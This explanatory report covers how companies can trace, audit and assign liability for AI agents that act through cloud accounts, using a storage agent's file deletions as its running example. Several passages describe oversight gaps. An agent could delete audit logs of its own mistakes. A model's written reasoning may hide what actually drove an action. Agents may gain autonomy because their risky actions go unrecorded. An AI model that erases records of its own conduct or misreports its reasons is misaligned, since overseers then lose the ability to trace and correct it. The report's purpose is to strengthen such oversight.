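|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | Web page | The engineer asks for the project to be cleared | b82c |
| 16:01 | Storage agent | It sends the task to the clean-up agent | b82c |
| 16:02 | Clean-up agent | It asks for a check on 412 files | b82c |
| 16:03 | Checking agent | It finds copies of 398 | b82c |
| 16:04 | AWS's log | The clean-up agent's role deletes 412 files | b82c, in the session name |

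By itself, AWS's log shows 412 permitted deletions. With the other records, the colleague can see that 14 files had no known copy and that the clean-up agent received that answer before going ahead. She can then look for the fault at that step instead of questioning the engineer about her instruction.

The identifier has to be kept through every handover. An ordinary storage log entry has no field for it, so here the company puts it in the session name. If another program carries out queued deletions an hour later, the identifier has to be stored with each queued item. Ordinary software should create it and pass it on, because a language model might drop it or reuse an old one. Even then, a matching identifier shows only that the programs labelled their records alike, not that the engineer authorised the final step.

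Joining records is hardest when the agents run on different companies' systems. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large businesses will have agents across several clouds, applications and models, and will need to govern them as one environment. She said she didn't think the industry had fully solved this. If the checking agent belongs to an outside archive company, that company may delete its records after a month or refuse to share them.

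### Records of what the agent did and why

Otsuka and colleagues define an AI agent's identity partly by how well its declared nature matches its observed behaviour. An audit log records much of that behaviour, but someone investigating a mistake usually wants the agent's reasons too. LoanLogics, a mortgage-audit technology company, wants an audit trail that shows why its agents made each decision, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

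Greenlight, an AWS service in preview, checks each of an agent's tool calls against approved rules and blocks those that break them. Because the rules are fixed, someone can work out exactly why Greenlight allowed or blocked a call. But a rule permitting deletion in the log bucket explains only why the deletion went through, not why the agent chose that file.

To investigate the choice, the company can keep three further kinds of record: the prompts, including the engineer's instruction and any documents the agent read; the tool calls and their results; and any reasoning the model wrote out before acting. The first two record events, but the written reasoning may not describe what caused the action. When researchers added hints to questions, models often gave the hinted answer and justified it without mentioning the hint.

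Suppose the storage agent wrote, "The audit is finished, so this folder is safe to remove." The colleague can check whether the audit was finished. She can also check the order of the tool calls to see whether the agent opened anything about the audit before deleting the folder. If it didn't, it had no evidence for its stated reason, and she should look for another explanation. If it opened a note marked "safe to remove after the audit", the stated reason is more plausible, though the agent might still have deleted the folder because its name contained "old".

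An engineer could test whether the note influenced the agent by rerunning the task in a test copy of the storage, 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the agent deleted the folder in 18 runs with the note and 2 without, the note clearly affects its behaviour. That would still only be evidence of a tendency, since nobody can rerun Thursday's decision. The engineer would also need the exact instructions, documents and model version, and the model's supplier may have retired that version.

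An agent's stated reasoning can still help an investigator by pointing to a document the agent misread or including an admission that it was guessing. The investigator should treat the reasoning as a lead to check against the other records, as she would an employee's explanation of a mistake.

### Privacy and how long to keep the records

Complete transcripts create a new store of sensitive data. If the storage agent reads a payroll file, its transcript may contain the salaries, and anyone who can read the transcript can see those salaries, even without access to payroll. Transcripts can also contain passwords and keys, just as Cloudflare's support cases contained API tokens. They also record what the engineer typed, possibly including remarks about colleagues, so an employer that keeps them to check on agents can easily end up using them to monitor staff.

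Agent transcripts also make deletion harder. A company might tell an agent to delete a former customer's records, then find a copy in the agent's own transcript. Keeping transcripts for only a week limits this problem but may destroy the evidence before anyone notices a mistake, since a missing invoice, for example, could go unnoticed until somebody prepares the annual accounts. AWS's free event history covers 90 days of management events, so a company that wants a longer record has to arrange it.

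A workable compromise is to keep different records for different periods. An entry with the time, role, file and correlation identifier contains relatively little personal information, so the company could keep it for several years if the law allows. It might delete full transcripts after 60 days unless someone has opened an investigation. In the longer record, it can store a document's name, version and hash instead of its text. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the contents, which lets an investigator confirm later that she has the same document. She can't recover the text from the hash if every copy is gone, so this protects privacy but loses some evidence.

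### Detecting changes to the log

Audit logs are often files in a bucket. Because they are old, large and rarely opened, the storage agent could classify them as unneeded. If it has permission to clean up logs, it could delete the evidence of its own mistakes without intending to hide them. The company should keep audit logs in a separate account where neither the agent nor the engineer can delete anything, preferably in storage that blocks changes for a set period.

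Tamper-evident logs make later changes detectable. One common method links each entry to the previous one:

*hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)*

Here *H* is the hash function, and *hₙ* is the hash stored with entry *n*. If somebody changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all of these hashes, so someone else has to sign the hashes or keep a copy of the latest one.

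AWS offers optional integrity checking for its audit log. Every hour it produces a signed file containing the hashes of the log files it has delivered, linked to the previous hour's file. A customer can use these signed files to check whether anyone has altered or removed a log file. They can't reveal a deletion of data that AWS never logged because data events were off, or a false name that the agent's software put in a tag. If the customer stores the agents' transcripts elsewhere, it has to protect them separately.

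### What an outside auditor could conclude

Cloud providers have begun to gather some of this evidence automatically. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, in the edition for Azure's Chinese cloud, explains how administrators can filter Entra's sign-in logs by whether an agent was involved and by type, such as an agent identity, an agent's user account or a blueprint. Entra's audit log of administrative changes, however, records agent events under older categories. A new agent identity appears as "Create service principal" and a new agent user account as "Create user". An auditor who wants to count the agents created last quarter therefore has to separate them from ordinary applications and people.

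The sign-in log can show that the storage agent obtained access to a service on Thursday at 15:01, but not which files it deleted there, so the auditor also needs the storage service's own log. An agent that uses the engineer's credentials would presumably appear under "Not Agentic", the filter's label for everything else. A short list of agent sign-ins could therefore mean that the company has few agents or that most of them use people's accounts.

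On 1 December 2026, AWS announced AWS Assurance, which MarketBeat (2026) describes as collecting evidence for compliance reviews. Head Topics' *AWS, AI 에이전트 통제 기술 '트러스트 인 디스' 공개* (2026) adds that the collection is automatic and serves both internal and external audits. KBY Technologies found few details in AWS's briefing, so it isn't yet clear which records the service collects or whether it covers agents outside AWS. AWS says its older evidence collector, Audit Manager, which closed to new customers on 30 April 2026, doesn't assess compliance and may not collect everything an audit needs.

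With a good set of these records, an auditor could conclude that logging was on throughout the quarter, that nobody had altered the log files since AWS delivered them, and that the sampled deletions under the agent's role matched approved tasks. She couldn't rule out other actions by the agent, because it might have used a key or a person's role that the collector didn't associate with it. She also couldn't establish from the agent's written reasoning why it chose each file it deleted.

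According to Head Topics, AWS's broader idea is that companies can give agents more autonomy as evidence builds up that the agents are trustworthy. If that evidence leaves out commands that agents run in a terminal, an agent could be given more autonomy partly because its riskiest actions were missing from its record.

Van der Hout told Observer that customers should consider independent assurance when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent's runtime and the security controls. KBY Technologies suggests asking AWS how a customer would show an auditor that a Greenlight rule had held. An auditor can test part of this without relying on the provider's reports. She could have the storage agent delete ten marked test files through AWS's MCP server, ten with a terminal command and ten with the old access key from GitHub. She would then ask the company's investigators to find all 30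 deletions in its logs and identify the agent behind each one, without telling them which route the agent had used.

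## How common these failures are

Evidence on how many real companies share the storage agent's problems comes from surveys of staff about their own organisations and from measurements that security companies take in their customers' systems. Surveys can cover things no system records, such as why a team keeps access it considers risky, but the answers depend on who gives them. In Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), 54% of top executives thought their company was completely effective at continuously enforcing least privilege, while 61% of the practitioners who do the work disagreed.

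### Rotation and standing access

The *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event*, from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, reports that 76% of organisations saw growth in non-human identities and 73% are deploying AI agents or automations that need credentials. The United States accounted for 85% of respondents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that the survey had over 500 respondents and gives the share using such agents or automations as 74%.

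The magazine also reports that 92% of organisations fail to rotate machine credentials on a 90-day cycle. This figure is easy to misread because it counts everyone except the 8% who told SANS that they rotate more than three-quarters of their credentials that often, including the 15% who didn't know their rate. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) also gives a more useful figure, which is that 59% rotate fewer than half of these credentials each quarter. If none of these groups overlap, another 18% rotate between half and three-quarters, which is far from ideal but not neglectful.

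Sophos's *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) seems to contradict this. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders, and about 72% said their organisations rotate or audit non-human identities at least quarterly. But an audit counts even if nobody replaces a key, and the question doesn't measure how many credentials they check or replace. A company that checks a list every quarter and rotates one key in ten would do well in Sophos's survey and badly in SANS's. Sophos emphasises that only 34% rotate or audit "regularly", meaning weekly or continually.

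Old keys are common. Datadog (2025) found that 59% of AWS IAM users, 55% of Google Cloud service accounts and 40% of Entra applications had a key more than a year old, which is longer than four 90-day rotation cycles.

For Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report*, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, all at organisations already using or piloting AI. Of these, 74% said that non-human identities and agents need standing access to meet uptime expectations, 73% agreed that such access increases risk, and 59% said they lacked a viable alternative. Asked to choose the biggest barrier to reducing standing access, however, only 15% picked the lack of alternatives, while 25% picked performance or reliability. Some of the 59% may therefore have an alternative that they don't trust to keep a service running.

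Delinea also found that 82% of respondents are very confident that they can discover non-human identities in their live systems, while 30% check those identities' activity in real time. These answers are compatible, although Delinea calls them a paradox. A company that compares its inventory with its cloud accounts every night could know nearly all its identities without watching them continuously. It would miss an identity that an agent created, used and deleted within an hour. But 90% of the same respondents admitted to some gap in what they can see, which is a stronger sign of overconfidence.

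### Ownership

Strata (2026), which sells identity software, reports that 28% of organisations in its survey with the Cloud Security Alliance can trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in every environment. This is a strict measure, because it excludes a company that can do so in nine environments out of ten. Organisations also assigned responsibility for agents to different teams, with 39% choosing security, 32% IT and 13% an AI team.

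Other Alliance surveys asked about procedures, which respondents are more likely to know. In one for Oasis Security, 78% of respondents had no formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities (Cloud Security Alliance (2026)). In another, for Token Security, 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 82% had found agents they didn't know about (Cloud Security Alliance (2026)). Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes similarly fragmented ownership in a survey of 228 respondents. Aembit, another identity company, paid for that survey and helped write its questions (Cloud Security Alliance (2026)).

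Veza (2025) provides the best measured figure. It analysed its customers' systems and found 824,000 accounts, about 8% of the total, with no owner in personnel records. These accounts were in sign-in directories, so the figure probably misses many keys and cloud roles. It also misses accounts whose owner is one in name only, such as a director who has inherited several hundred agents. The process for employees fails too. In the same data, 78,000 former employees still had working credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory*.

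### Why the ratios disagree

Publishers often introduce the subject with a ratio of non-human to human identities. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* (Cabra, 2025) gives the highest of the ratios below, based on the systems of Entro Security's customers. SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1* adds Entro's ratio from a year earlier.

| Ratio | Publisher | Basis |
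|---|---|---|
| 17 to 1 | Veza | Customers' systems, 2025 |
| 46 to 1, then 82 to 1 a year later | Others' estimates, quoted by Delinea | Analysts and industry |
| 109 to 1 | Palo Alto Networks | Survey of 2,930 decision-makers, spring 2026 |
| 92 to 1, then 144 to 1 a year later | Cabra and SC Media | Entro's customers, to mid-2025 |

The ratio of machine identities to employees depends heavily on what the publisher counts. Palo Alto Networks includes secrets, certificates and tokens as well as service accounts and agents. If a company has 100 employees and 1,500 programs, counting each program once gives a ratio of 15 to 1. If each program has an account, a key and a certificate, counting all three gives 45 to 1.

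The kind of company affects the ratio as much. With 5,000 programs, a software firm with 100 staff has a ratio of 50 to 1, while a supermarket chain with 10,000 staff has one program for every two people. In a survey by the identity company ConductorOne, only 47% of organisations reported more non-human identities than human users (Digital IT News, *ConductorOne Future of Identity Report Released*). The average ratio can still be very high if a few companies have enormous numbers of programs. For example, if nine companies have a ratio of 1 to 1 and one has a ratio of 1,081 to 1, the average is 109 to 1.

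Some of the numbers are also hard to believe as counts. The 109 in Palo Alto Networks' ratio includes 79 AI agents per person, or 79,000 agents at a company with 1,000 employees. Some respondents may have counted every short-lived sub-agent, but it seems more likely that many were guessing.

Measured ratios of non-human to human identities have their own problems. Entro reports that non-human identities grew by 44% in a year while the ratio grew by 56%. Both can be true of the same group only if the number of human identities fell by about 8%, so part of the rise may come from a change in Entro's customers. Veza's ratio of 17 to 1 depends on which people it counted. Its other figures imply about 22 million machine identities and 10 million directory accounts, a ratio closer to 2 to 1.

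These ratios are little use for judging risk. Veza found that 2,188 machine identities, about 0.01% of the total, controlled 80% of its customers' cloud resources. A company would learn more from finding the few identities that control most of its own cloud resources than from counting all of its machine identities.

### Unused permissions

According to Sonrai Security's *How AI Agents Accumulate Permissions Over Time and the Associated Security Risks*, over 90% of the permissions held by cloud identities, human and non-human, go unused. Cabra reports that nearly 9% of non-human identities on AWS have more access than they use. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of permissions and the second is a share of identities. Suppose nine agents have ten permissions each and use them all, while a tenth has 5,000 and uses ten. Then 98% of the permissions are unused, although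 only one agent in ten has more than it uses.

Definitions can also change within one company. Help Net Security's *The proliferation of non-human identities* repeated Entro's earlier claim that 97% of non-human identities had excessive privileges. Entro Security's *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* says its research combined customer data, surveys and other organisations' reports, but does not say what counts as excessive. The drop from 97% to 9% is almost certainly due to a change in what Entro measured rather than a widespread removal of excessive privileges.

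The best independent check is an academic paper, *Permissions on the Loose*, which reports that 47.7% of 789 real serverless applications (programs built from small cloud functions) had excess permissions, and 18.8% had an unnecessary permission that could be used to gain further access. The paper's description of the problem as endemic is fair, though slightly more than half the applications had no excess permissions. For AI agents, the closest measurement comes from the security company Tenable (2026), which found that 18% of organisations had over-privileged roles available to AWS's AI services.

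Some unused permissions are still needed. A 90-day observation period will miss a once-a-year task about three times in four, and permission to restore a backup may go unused for years and still be the one the company needs most in an emergency. Veza's finding that 38% of accounts are dormant has the same weakness, because it counts an account as dormant after 90 days without activity. *Permissions on the Loose* largely avoids this problem by analyzing the program's code, but that method can't show what an agent will need.

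### The 76% and 17% incident rates

*The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) reports that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to the task. Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 infrastructure security leaders by telephone in December 2025 for Teleport, which sells identity software. Teleport calls excess access the most predictive factor in the survey, but the headline of its press release makes a causal claim, that over-privileged systems "drive" incident rates 4.5 times higher (Teleport (2026)).

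Teleport doesn't give the size of either group, but its other results provide a clue. In the survey, 70% said their AI had more access than a person would get for the same job. If those are the over-privileged organisations, the overall incident rate should be:

*0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%*

Teleport reports 59%, which is a close match. The 17% would then be based on about 60 organisations, roughly ten of which had an incident. Chance alone could easily move that figure anywhere from 9% to 28%, but it couldn't account for the whole gap.

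If this reconstruction is right, the labels are a bigger problem, because they are based on whether an agent has more access than a person, not on whether it has more than its task needs. The storage agent needs to read 40 buckets every Monday, which no employee does, so it could be labelled as having too much access. An agent with exactly the engineer's administrator permissions would count as properly limited, even if its task needed less.

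The 59% also combines confirmed incidents (35 percentage points) with suspected ones that the organisation couldn't prove (24 points). And the same person described both the access and the incidents, so an incident may have changed how they judged the access. A manager whose agent has just deleted the wrong folder will readily say that it had too much access, while a manager with an identical agent and no accident may call its access appropriate.

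Company size and detection could widen the gap further. In an invented example, least privilege has no effect, and 80% of large companies have an incident, because they run many agents, compared with 20% of small ones. If large companies make up 85% of the over-privileged group and 15% of the other, the incident rates would be 71% and 29%. If companies in the second group also have little monitoring, and so overlook both their agents' excess permissions and four in ten of their incidents, their reported rate would fall to 17%. Teleport publishes no incident rates by size that would test these inputs. But detection does vary with size. Sophos found that 19% of breached companies with 100 to 250 employees failed to detect and stop their worst identity attack before it did damage, compared with 11% of those with 1,001 to 3,000.

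Teleport's own results show how easily such a pattern can mislead. Organisations confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Confidence itself is unlikely to be the cause. The confident organisations probably use more AI, so more can go wrong, and they may also give it more access. A survey by the security company Netwrix is consistent with this explanation. Breach rates were 43% where AI had greatly increased the number of identities needing access and 11% where it had changed that number little, and the gap persisted among companies with better security practices (Digital IT News' *Netwrix Data and Identity Report Reveals Gaps in AI Security Readiness*).

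Excess access surely does some harm. The Amazon Q attacker could change the extension because a token had write permission it didn't need. But the survey can't establish how much harm excess access does, so the 4.5 figure is too unreliable to use in a budget request. A large company could get a better estimate by narrowing the permissions of a randomly chosen half of its agents, then using the same logs to count incidents in both halves for six months.

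### Allowing for who publishes the figures

Most of these figures come from companies that sell identity or security products, or from surveys they paid for. SANS also has sponsors, but says they had no role in the design or analysis. A commercial interest doesn't make a number false, but it does influence which questions a company asks and which answer it puts in the headline. Customer data can be biased in either direction. Entro argues that its customers are more careful than most companies, but some may have bought the product because they already had a problem.

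Sophos's finding that weak management of non-human identities contributed to 41% of identity breaches covers only the 510 organisations that failed to stop their worst attack. Of these, 207 chose this cause, often alongside others. They make up about 4% of the 5,000 surveyed. The share of organisations reporting an identity-related breach in the past year also varied widely, from 55% for SANS to 71% for Sophos, 80% for ConductorOne and 90% for Palo Alto Networks.

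The best-supported finding is that many companies keep keys for years, because Datadog read the keys' ages from real accounts and SANS's respondents admitted much the same. Excess permissions are also clearly common, since academics with no product to sell found them in almost half the applications they examined. The reported lack of formal procedures for creating and retiring agents is reasonably credible too. Several surveys found it, and respondents have little reason to make their own companies look worse, though vendors were behind all of those surveys. The ratios and the 4.5-fold difference are not reliable as precise measurements.

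AWS, Google and Microsoft could publish better data without running another survey. They can see key ages and permission use across all their customers, including those that never buy a security product, and could release anonymised distributions by company size. Insurers may have data that could link controls to losses. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, 98% of respondents said insurance requirements had influenced their spending on identity security, so insurers presumably know which controls many customers say they have and which customers later file claims.

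Ownership needs a different test, because a provider can see who is listed as an identity's owner but not whether that person accepts responsibility for it. An independent researcher could pick 100 non-human identities at random from each of several dozen companies, write to the listed owners, and count how many can explain within a week what the identity does.

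## What laws, standards and auditors require, and who is liable

The US government's catalogue of security controls and the payment card industry's standard both cover service accounts, though neither deals fully with what an AI agent can do with one. They therefore don't support the common explanation that these failures happen because security rules cover only people, so nobody makes a company review a program's access or name someone to answer for it.

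### What NIST requires for accounts

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of security measures. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies follow it voluntarily or because they sell to the government. Its control on account management, AC-2, lists service accounts among its examples of account types, alongside individual, shared and temporary ones. An organisation that applies AC-2 has to:

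- decide which types of account it allows and prohibits;
- assign account managers;
- specify each account's privileges;
- require approval before anyone creates an account;
- monitor accounts and review them at set intervals;
- notify account managers when an account is no longer necessary, or when a user leaves or changes job;
- disable and remove accounts according to a written policy.

For the storage agent's service account, this covers three of the four parts of the accountability gap. The recorded reason is the weakest part, because AC-2 requires the organisation to authorise access based on "intended system usage" but not to write down why the account exists.

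AC-2(3), an addition to NIST's control AC-2, requires an organisation to disable accounts that have expired, have been inactive for a set time or "are no longer associated with a user or individual". The last condition comes close to describing an orphaned identity. NIST includes this addition in its baselines, or recommended sets of controls, for systems where a failure would do moderate or serious harm.

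AC-2 leaves many details for the organisation to fill in, including who approves accounts and how often to review them. An agency could set the review interval to "every three years" and still meet the wording. Some of the events that require notice to account managers are personnel changes. When an engineer resigns, the account managers are notified about her own account, but they are notified about her agent's account only if someone has recorded that the two are linked.

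### What the payment card standard requires

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that handle payment card data, mostly through their contracts with banks and card companies. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2022) defines an account as something that identifies "an individual or process", so the term includes software. The Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) has parallel rules for individuals' accounts and software accounts.

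| | Accounts that people use | Application and system accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for permissions | The person's job | The least that the program needs to run |
| Access review | At least every six months | At intervals the company sets in a written risk analysis |
| Test in the review | Whether access still suits the job | Whether access still suits the program's function |
| Sign-off | Management | Management |
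| New password | Every 90 days if it is the only safeguard, or real-time checks instead | At intervals the company sets, and whenever someone suspects a leak |

The rules in the right-hand column were only recommendations until 31 March 2025. Since then, a company that reviews employees' accounts but ignores the programs that can reach card data does not meet the standard. Its assessor must examine the documented results of past reviews and interview the people responsible. Schellman, which assesses companies against the standard, advises them to hold service accounts to the rules they already apply to human administrators, such as role-based access and least privilege.

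The standard's ban on writing passwords into scripts and configuration files covers only accounts that a person could also log in to, so the access key that the engineer stored for the agent might fall outside it. However, the standard separately requires encryption for stored passwords. If none of the 40 buckets holds card data and the agent can't reach any system that does, the standard may not apply to the agent.

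The standard also requires a company to be able to trace every user's actions to an individual. An assessor who checks only that each action has a name beside it would accept a log that lists a coding assistant's deletions under the engineer's name.

### How auditors treat service accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting, and larger companies must also have an outside auditor test those controls. A service account matters to this audit if it could affect the financial statements, for example by posting entries to the ledger or installing new versions of the ledger software. The auditor will want to know who approved the account, who can use its credentials, and whether one person can both change the software and deploy the change.

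Under AS 2201, the US standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, the severity of a weakness depends on what could go wrong, whether or not anything has. An agent with permission to alter the ledger could therefore contribute to a "material weakness", the most serious category, even if it has never used the permission. Other controls, such as a monthly comparison of the ledger with bank statements, can reduce the severity.

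For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls so that its customers don't each have to. The American Institute of CPAs publishes the criteria, along with illustrative points that aren't compulsory. One of these points is that a company registers and authorises new software before giving it credentials, and removes the credentials when the software goes out of use. Each company describes its own controls, and the accountant tests those. A company that reviews its service accounts every quarter and one that checks them only at creation can both receive clean reports. A customer has to read the description of the controls to find out which approach its provider takes.

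Auditors also usually test a sample of accounts. Suppose a company has 500 service accounts, ten of them orphaned, and the auditor picks 25 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is about 40%. Short-lived sub-agents are even harder to catch. If a company's agents start 2,000 sub-agents in a 90-day quarter and each exists for ten minutes, a list of the accounts that exist at a random moment will include an average of 0.15 of them. The auditor should therefore sample from the log of every account created during the quarter.

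### What these rules miss about agents

Both sets of rules cover accounts and their permissions in much more detail than delegation. SP 800-53 recognises processes that act on behalf of users, but AC-2 doesn't require a record of whom an account is acting for. If five colleagues use the storage agent, one approved account with a named manager meets the control, even if nobody can tell which of the five the agent was acting for.

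The standards also leave out changes in an agent's behaviour. The card standard's review compares a program's access with its function, which works if the function stays the same between reviews. An agent's behaviour can change when its supplier updates the model or a colleague rewrites an instruction, and neither event triggers a new review. SP 800-53 has separate controls on changes to a system's configuration. An organisation could sensibly treat the agent's instructions as configuration, but it would have to think of doing so itself.

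The closest match for sub-agents is AC-2(8), which covers accounts that a system creates automatically at run time for entities it didn't previously know. It requires the organisation to plan for these accounts with trust relationships and business rules. But NIST's baselines don't include it, and it doesn't require each new account to have fewer permissions than its creator. Another control in the catalogue can forbid a program from granting any of its privileges to others. That would prevent a sub-agent from gaining too much access, but it would also prevent the storage agent from delegating any work.

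### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST has started to work on these gaps. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) and asked the public for advice. Their questions show how much was still open:

| Subject | What they asked |
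|---|---|
| Identification | What information an agent's identity needs, and whether it should stay fixed or change with each task |
| Authentication | What counts as strong proof of an agent's identity, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys |
| Authorization | How to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions |
| Delegation | How to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and how to tie the agent to a person who approves its actions |
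| Non-repudiation | How to record actions and intent so that nobody can later deny them, and link them to a human's authorisation |

They also asked how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. A contractor might be allowed to read both a list of meeting rooms and a folder of travel receipts, but a summary of the two could reveal that the company is negotiating a merger.

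The paper's candidate standards include the Model Context Protocol, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM. They also include Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and policies as one connected graph and can update policies when an event occurs. Most of these standards already exist in some form, which fits the project's aim of applying existing standards to agents.

The initial project covers agents inside a company, where the company has more control over them and can see more of what they do, and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. That is a reasonable place to start, but it postpones the case where existing standards are weakest.

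Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received over 600 formal responses. NIST's *Back to the Future*, which draws on those responses, warns that people who share their credentials with agents create accountability gaps, especially in finance and health care, where it matters that nobody can deny making a transaction. It also warns against relying too much on human approval. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

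The main step since then came on 27 October, when *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A separate system should decide what the agent may do, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the centre has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously.

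### Control overlays for agents

The principles and the planned guide are both voluntary. A second NIST project could have more effect on audits because it builds on the SP 800-53 control catalogue. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a version of the catalogue adapted to one kind of system, with the controls fully specified and guidance added. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. DHInsights gives coding assistants as an example of the first and says the second covers agents that coordinate on complex workflows.

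Progress has been slower here. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists both agent overlays as proposed, and the only detailed outline, from January 2026, covers predictive AI. (The project's name changed in October, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) A good agent overlay could fill in some of AC-2's blanks by requiring, for example, a new access review whenever an agent gets a new tool or its instructions change, and a named person for every agent that can start others.

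### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, and on the companies that make it. Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, assign people with suitable competence, training and authority to oversee it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A company that deletes its agents' transcripts after 60 days would have to check whether any of them count as such logs. The maker must design the system so that a person can override or stop it.

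Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act's list includes recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams and safety components of critical infrastructure. The Act also covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. The storage agent is probably not high-risk, even if it can delete every file the company has. But if the company used the same model to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk even with read-only access to one bucket. This makes sense for a law that mainly protects people's safety and rights, but it means the Act does little to govern broad cloud permissions as such.

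Companies also have more time to prepare. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

### EU cybersecurity and financial-resilience law

Other EU laws apply more directly to the storage agent. The NIS2 Directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. These organisations must have policies on access control and supplier security, and must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Senior managers must approve and oversee the security measures, and national law must make it possible to hold them liable for violations.

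A 2024 regulation under NIS2 requires cloud providers, data centres and some other digital businesses to manage the full life cycle of identities for their systems as well as their users. This comes close to a legal duty to govern non-human identities, but it doesn't apply to most cloud customers.

Banks, insurers and other financial firms have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since January 2025. Its detailed rules require them to limit shared and generic accounts and to review access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. A firm remains fully responsible for its own compliance when it buys technology from a supplier, so a bank that rents a storage agent can't excuse the agent's excessive permissions to its regulator by saying the vendor chose them.

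### Why the agent can't be liable

In law, an "agent" is a person or organisation that acts for another, the principal, and can bind the principal to a contract. An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense. It has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and it owns nothing to pay damages with. Courts have generally treated software as a tool and asked which person or company was responsible for it.

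In the best-known recent example, Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, in 2022 that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. A US federal appeals court reached a similar result in 1972, when it held State Farm to an insurance policy that the company's computer had renewed by mistake.

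Since January 2026, a California statute has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the damage.

Liability is harder to assign when it depends on what someone knew. In 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led a customer's trading program to sell Ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing among other things that they rested on a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against it in 2020. To establish what the seller knew, the court looked at the programmer's state of mind, because the program always responded to the same input in the same way. The storage agent can respond differently to the same input. If it deletes a folder because of a note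 its developer never saw, the developer's knowledge reveals little about the decision.

### The company, the vendor and the employee

The company that deploys the agent is usually the first to face a claim. If the storage agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will probably first claim breach of contract. If the company promised to keep the files, it has broken that promise regardless of which tool it used.

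Someone without a contract may have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, in which a failure to take a precaution is negligent if:

*B < P × L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose keeping deleted files recoverable for 30 days would cost $6,000 a year, and without that precaution there is a 1% chance each year that the agent will wrongly delete files worth $2 million to other people. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so a company that doesn't take the precaution looks careless. Courts seldom have such exact numbers, and in many places they also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

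Standards such as AC-2 can help a court decide what reasonable care involves. Common practice is a weaker guide. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. For the same reason, a company that never replaces its agents' keys would probably get little help in court from surveys showing that other companies don't either.

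The company may then try to recover its loss from the vendor. Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability, commonly to one year's fees. If the company pays $24,000 a year for an agent that causes a $2 million loss, it could recover at most 1.2% of that loss under such a limit.

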